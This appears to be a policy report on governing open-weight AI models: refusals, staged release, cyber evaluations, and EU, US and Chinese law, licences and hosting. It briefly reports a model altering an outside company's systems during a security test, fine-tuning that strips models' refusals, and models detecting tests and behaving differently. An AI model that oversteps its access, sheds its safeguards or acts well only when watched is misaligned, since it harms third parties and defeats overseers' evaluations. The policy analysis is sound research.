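In medicine, the person asking should often be the one who decides what a model will answer. An adult who wants to know the risks of combining a prescribed medicine with alcohol has a strong claim to a frank answer, and a model's maker in another country has little basis for refusing. A hospital has a different claim, because it knows its staff, answers to regulators and patients, and may need its assistant to discuss lethal doses so that nurses can avoid them. With open weights, the hospital can set the rule for such discussions itself. The claim to a frank answer weakens when the person asking is a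 child or is thinking of suicide, and then a parent, a school or the app's maker has good reason to set stricter limits.

Security research is harder because a wrong decision harms other people, and a defender's request can look just like an attacker's, as it did in Hugging Face's case. A hosted provider could check who is asking and give approved defenders more freedom. But the provider would then decide who counts as a defender, and a small company or an independent researcher may be unable to prove in time that they qualify. Releasing the weights removes this check for both defenders and attackers.

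Political censorship gives the strongest reason to let users change a model. China's 2023 rules for generative AI services apply to both open and closed models, and Özcan and colleagues describe content control as a main focus of the rules. A model built to satisfy such rules may refuse to discuss a massacre or may repeat the official account of it, which protects the government, not the user. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity, which later signed the July letter, published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to answer questions on subjects China censors. If DeepSeek had not released R1's weights, users could only have asked the company to change the model.

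The same kind of training can remove a refusal to help with a biological weapon. No known method lets users undo only illegitimate refusals, and people would disagree about which those are. A maker could reserve its firmest safeguards, such as leaving knowledge out of the weights, for a short list of mass-casualty weapons that most governments and citizens agree on. It could leave other refusals to users and the institutions responsible for them. It could also publish the list, with reasons for each entry, so that outsiders could challenge it. This would not satisfy the vaccine researcher who needs the missing virology, but it would limit how much the maker's own opinions determine what the model refuses.

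### Staged release

A developer that is unsure whether to publish a model's weights can use a staged release, giving access to more people step by step and stopping if it finds a serious problem. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019, publishing four versions from the smallest to the largest over nine months.

Tse and colleagues recommend releasing models of intermediate risk in stages. They would publish a model in full if the danger remains broadly acceptable even after someone removes its safeguards, and suspend the release if the model crosses a line, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. For models in between, the developer could first let vetted researchers study the model, offer it as a hosted service or approve each download.

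GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro show what makers can learn about a model while they hold back its weights. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but didn't release the weights, because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. KIberblick reports that the model scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into working attacks, up from 24.4 for the previous version. Z.AI spent two more weeks on safety evaluation, according to *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, and published the weights on 28 August.

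In its own evaluation, Moonshot found that Kimi K3.1 Pro's skill at attacking software came from security material in its training data, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. The company therefore removed that material for the open release and compared the result with a version trained on it. The share of tasks solved on an internal test with real, recently disclosed flaws fell from 90.5% to 81.0%. Maier considers this comparison rare and worth having, but points out that 81% is still high for a model anyone can download. Moonshot offered the model as a hosted service on 24 October and published the weights 11 days later.

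Governments can also test a model during this period. AISI and its American counterpart ran their 32-step attack and other tests on the earlier Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. NIST, the agency that houses the American institute, reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on the same preliminary cyber tests. In 41 tasks involving flaws in part of the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never succeeded in running arbitrary code, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* adds that the testers could run only some of their evaluations because of how they accessed the model, which made their overall estimate less certain.

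A maker that hosts its model can also see what real users ask, which harmless requests the model refuses and how people try to get round its refusals. It cannot learn this way what someone will do with altered weights, so it also needs worst-case tests. Tse and colleagues add that advanced models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in an evaluation may not carry over to ordinary use.

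Two weeks is also a short time to find out what a new model can do. Epoch AI published its finding about GLM-5.3 and Firefox on 29 October, two months after Z.AI released the weights.

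## What law and licences can require of a model anyone can copy

While only the developer holds a model's weights, regulators know who must follow a rule about refusals. Once the weights are published, copies can reach people regulators may never identify. Rules can apply when a developer trains a model, when it publishes the weights, when a site hosts them, when a business uses them, or when someone does harm with them. A regulator deals with a small number of companies at the first two stages, but with anyone who has a copy after that.

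### Training

A law could make even altered copies safer by requiring developers to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) lists a similar Californian law, in force since January 2026. A summary may help outsiders guess whether a developer filtered out dangerous material, but neither law requires filtering.

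The US government also controls the computing power that training needs. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that covers advanced chips and, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), some remote use of foreign data centres. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) describes the rule's aim as stopping Chinese AI companies from using American chips remotely. The rule may delay a Chinese developer's next model, but it does not affect weights already published or what the next model refuses.

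### Release in the European Union

The AI Act gives the developer of any general-purpose model four basic duties, none of which concerns refusals. The developer must write technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties. The licence must let anyone use, modify and share the model, and the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Under 2025 guidelines from the European Commission, a licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research, or if it makes companies with many users ask for separate permission. Meta's Llama licence doesn't qualify, because it requires such permission from companies with more than 700 million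 monthly users.

The exemption does not apply if a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate models trained with less computation as posing systemic risk. The developer of any such model, open or closed, must test it, including with adversarial methods, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

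Some strong open-weight models may fall below the threshold. A common estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. Reflection AI's Beam uses 23 billion of its 501 billion weights at a time, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. With 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining, that gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold, before counting later training. Unless that later training was very heavy or the Commission designated it, Beam would escape the systemic-risk duties, despite its strong results on questions about dangerous pathogens.

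For models above the threshold, a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 comes closest to requiring that safeguards survive modification. Developers who sign it promise safeguards robust enough to withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and must take into account how they release the model. The code sets no minimum, such as a number of training steps that a refusal must survive. A developer would struggle to meet a strict minimum, because tamper-resistant training has done poorly in outside tests. It could instead show that the model is safe enough with its refusals removed, or decide not to publish it. Developers that decline to sign the code, as Meta did, must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

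These duties mostly don't apply to people who alter a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model counts as the developer of a new one only if they use more than about a third of the original training computation. A model with eight billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations to train, so the limit would be 2.4 × 10²³. A clinic that fine-tunes it on ten million tokens of letters uses about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, half a million times less than the limit. The threshold spares the clinic paperwork, but it also exempts someone who removes the model's refusals and republishes it.

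An amendment in force since July 2026 mainly changed other parts of the Act. It postponed duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, and banned apps that make fake nude images of real people. The Commission can demand that a developer withdraw a dangerous general-purpose model, but this would not remove existing copies.

### Release in the United States

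No federal law requires a developer to test a model or make it refuse anything before publishing its weights. The table separates existing rules from plans that may never become law.

| American measure | Status by late 2026 | What it means for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Federal review before release | Voluntary | Excludes them |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Covers the most heavily trained models, open or closed |
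| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in 2027 | Covers large developers |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Passed in May 2026 | Would require incident reports |
| Public disclosure of Chinese models by businesses | Under discussion | Would discourage their use |
| China FIREWALL Act | Bill before the House | Would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Proposal | Would bar the Defense Department from using many Chinese models and their derivatives |

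President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created the voluntary review. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quotes a clause stating that the order's section on the review does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The review covers only closed models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and does not restrict open models after release. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House has no plans to publish the details, so outsiders cannot check them. Federal testers can still examine open models on their own initiative, as they did with Kimi K3.

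MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, objects that excluding open-weight models lets a company's decision to publish the weights determine whether a model needs testing. In August 2026, for example, Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. An earlier, closed version had reached an outside company's systems during a security test and altered them. MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing the weights should exempt the newer version from the same scrutiny.

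The law could require tests of open models with their safeguards removed, like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. This requirement wouldn't assume that refusals last, so it answers the usual objection that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. It is a better answer than MacCarthy's, which is that closed models can lose their safeguards too.

State laws cover open models. California's SB 53 applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't set a standard for refusals. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care that their models, including cheaply fine-tuned copies, did not cause critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September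 2024.

The federal government may try to override state AI laws. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that seeks to counter these laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. The paper also describes March 2026 recommendations for a single federal approach, which need Congress to act.

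### Export controls

Export controls usually require a licence to send certain goods or technology to foreigners, but American rules have long excluded published information. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not published weights. The Trump administration abandoned it that May.

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to a model for the first time. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a possible way around the models' cyber safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government later reversed its decision on Fable 5. The day after the order, Z.AI published GLM-5.2, which anyone could download and keep. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that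 such export controls push foreign customers towards Chinese open models.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work if they are applied at the right points. Before publication, the US government could order an American developer to withhold its weights. An order after publication would come too late, and a Chinese developer would not need an American licence to publish its own model. Just Security warns that export controls would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States.

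### Whether weights are speech

An American developer could use the First Amendment, which protects free speech, to challenge a ban on publishing weights. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that forbid publication in advance. In encryption cases around the turn of the century, federal appeals judges treated source code as speech because programmers use it to share ideas.

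*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that sharing weights is not generally protected as speech because weights mainly give instructions to a machine. By contrast, an essay in Lawfare, an online legal journal, argues that language models have a clear claim to count as pure speech because they are made from expression and model expression. The government would then need a compelling reason for any restriction and would have to tailor it narrowly. Rozenshtein's argument seems sound for most users, who never look at the weights, but less convincing for researchers who exchange weights to study how models work.

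Even if weights are not speech, restricting their release may raise constitutional problems. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but still classes a restriction on open release as an administrative prior restraint. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers the question unsettled and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. Courts have required film licensing schemes, for example, to provide quick decisions and prompt access to a judge.

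A law that dictated what a model must refuse would also face a First Amendment objection. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) argues that companies exercise protected editorial control when they shape a model's guardrails. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) sees similar problems in regulating the documents that set out a model's values. Disclosure duties may also be open to challenge, and *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) points to California as an early test case. But Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a chatbot's opinions are often not communication from any person. A law based on whether a model can help someone build a weapon would probably be easier to defend than one that lists subjects the model may not discuss.

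### China's rules

China regulates public AI services closely and has so far let companies publish model weights. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that every public-facing service must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before it launches. More than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025.

A Chinese technical standard from 2024, TC260-003, requires a service to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, on subjects such as terrorism and subverting the state. The service may refuse no more than 5% of a second set that it should answer. These rules limit both dangerous answers and over-refusal, but they also enforce political censorship. The standard applies to services, so someone running a downloaded model privately doesn't have to meet either limit.

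In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for ensuring security and controllability. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, sees a tension between these aims that the government has yet to resolve. He argues that Beijing could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, by law or otherwise, so it must have found the risk from models such as Kimi K3 acceptable.

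Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change this, because the state already watches the platforms they would need to reach people. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely reason for change. Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that analysts thought regulation might soon change. A month later, Webster found the policy still undecided.

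The Chinese government also has reasons to let releases continue. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, argues that wide use of Chinese models leads to improvements that attract more users. A ban on releases would give up that advantage, and models already published would remain in use abroad.

### Licences and hosting sites

A developer can use a licence to forbid harmful uses of a model, but many choose not to. Z.AI published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Meta's Llama licence includes an acceptable-use policy that bans help with weapons and military applications, among other things.

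To enforce such a policy, the developer has to discover the misuse, identify the person responsible and sue in a court with jurisdiction over them. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted a Llama model for military use. Meta said this broke its policy, but the company had limited means of enforcing it. The misuse became known because the researchers had published papers, which most people who misuse a model would not do. It is also unclear whether copyright, the usual basis for a software licence, covers a model's weights, which are numbers set by a computer.

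Licences work better against established businesses, which have lawyers and something to lose if they break the terms. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. This requirement helps a developer get paid, but it doesn't stop someone who wants to misuse the model from removing its refusals.

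Hosting sites are easier to find than individual users, and they can act without going to court. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on abusive posts from an internet forum. But models that are taken down often reappear elsewhere. Civitai, a site for image models, banned models made to depict real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. Two months later the news site 404 Media found more than 5,000 models formerly hosted on Civitai on Hugging Face. Casper and colleagues counted thousands of text models altered to disable safeguards, which also suggests that sites do not remove such models systematically.

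The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting sites to let people report illegal content, and a site can become liable if it knowingly leaves such content up. A text model isn't illegal merely because it refuses less, so these rules apply to few altered models. American law generally protects sites from liability for what their users upload.

MacCarthy proposes banning models that fail a safety assessment and enforcing the ban through hosting sites and cloud companies. He compares this to gun control, which he thinks improves safety even though some criminals still get guns. Such a ban could hinder use of the largest models, since most people would have to rent machines to run them. It would do less to restrict a model that fits on a laptop, because anyone who has downloaded a copy can run it without a cloud company. Foreign sites would also need to cooperate, and MacCarthy hopes the United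 States and China can agree on that.

### Business use

A company that builds a product on an open-weight model is easier to hold responsible than an anonymous user. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective software, including AI, even if they were not careless. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A company that sells an assistant built on such software is still liable, so it has a financial reason to check that its fine-tuning hasn't weakened the model's refusals. The directive doesn't cover someone who alters a model for private use.

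American proposals about business use mostly concern a model's country of origin. The idea of restricting Chinese open-weight models prompted the open letter of July 2026 but had not led to a ban by November. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, says officials were instead discussing whether to make companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service and says it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American providers.

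Congress is considering stronger measures. The China FIREWALL Act, as Zhou describes it, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them, with exceptions such as security research. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would also cover models made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging listed Chinese ones. Such a rule would be hard to enforce because, as the House Homeland Security Committee observes, people can rename an adapted model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

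*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committee also wants to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Excluding Chinese models would not show whether their American replacements refuse dangerous requests. The committee also proposes an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product, which could help a hospital find out whether its assistant derives from a model whose refusals someone has removed.

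Businesses are resisting broad limits on open-weight models. In December 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to them (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### The harmful act

Breaking into a bank's computers is a crime whether the attacker uses a closed, open or altered model. The June order also told federal agencies to prioritise prosecuting AI-enabled cyberattacks (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*). Criminal law doesn't restrict legitimate users, but it does nothing to make a model refuse dangerous requests.

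Prosecution also depends on catching the offender. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source tool with a DeepSeek model. Prosecution can deter some people and stop others from repeating an attack. But a biological weapon might kill many people before anyone traced it, so punishment is a poor substitute for prevention.

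Lawmakers can also make certain altered models illegal. In 2025 the British government introduced a bill to criminalise possessing, making or distributing AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse material. A ban suits a model with no lawful purpose, but a general model without refusals is harder to ban because a security researcher, for example, may have good reasons to use one.

### What each duty would reveal about users

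Rules for developers don't have to reduce the privacy of people who run models locally. A developer can filter training data or test a model before release without knowing who will use it. Other duties reveal more about users, as the table shows.

| Duty | What someone learns about the user |
|---|---|
| Filter training data or test before release | Nothing |
| Remove a model from a hosting site | Nothing new |
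| Make businesses disclose their models | Which models a company uses, but not what its customers ask |
| Check identity before a download | Who chose which model, but not what they ask it |
| Check the identity of cloud customers | Who rents the computers, and how many |
| Monitor or report conversations | What the user asks, and perhaps the answers |

Checking people's identity before they download a model would intrude considerably on their privacy for little benefit. A patient might not want a record of downloading a model to ask about addiction, while someone planning to misuse the model could get the same file from a friend. Checking the identity of people who rent enough computers to run the largest models would affect far fewer private users.

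A duty to monitor conversations would defeat the purpose of a local model, and it would have the same problems as client-side scanning.
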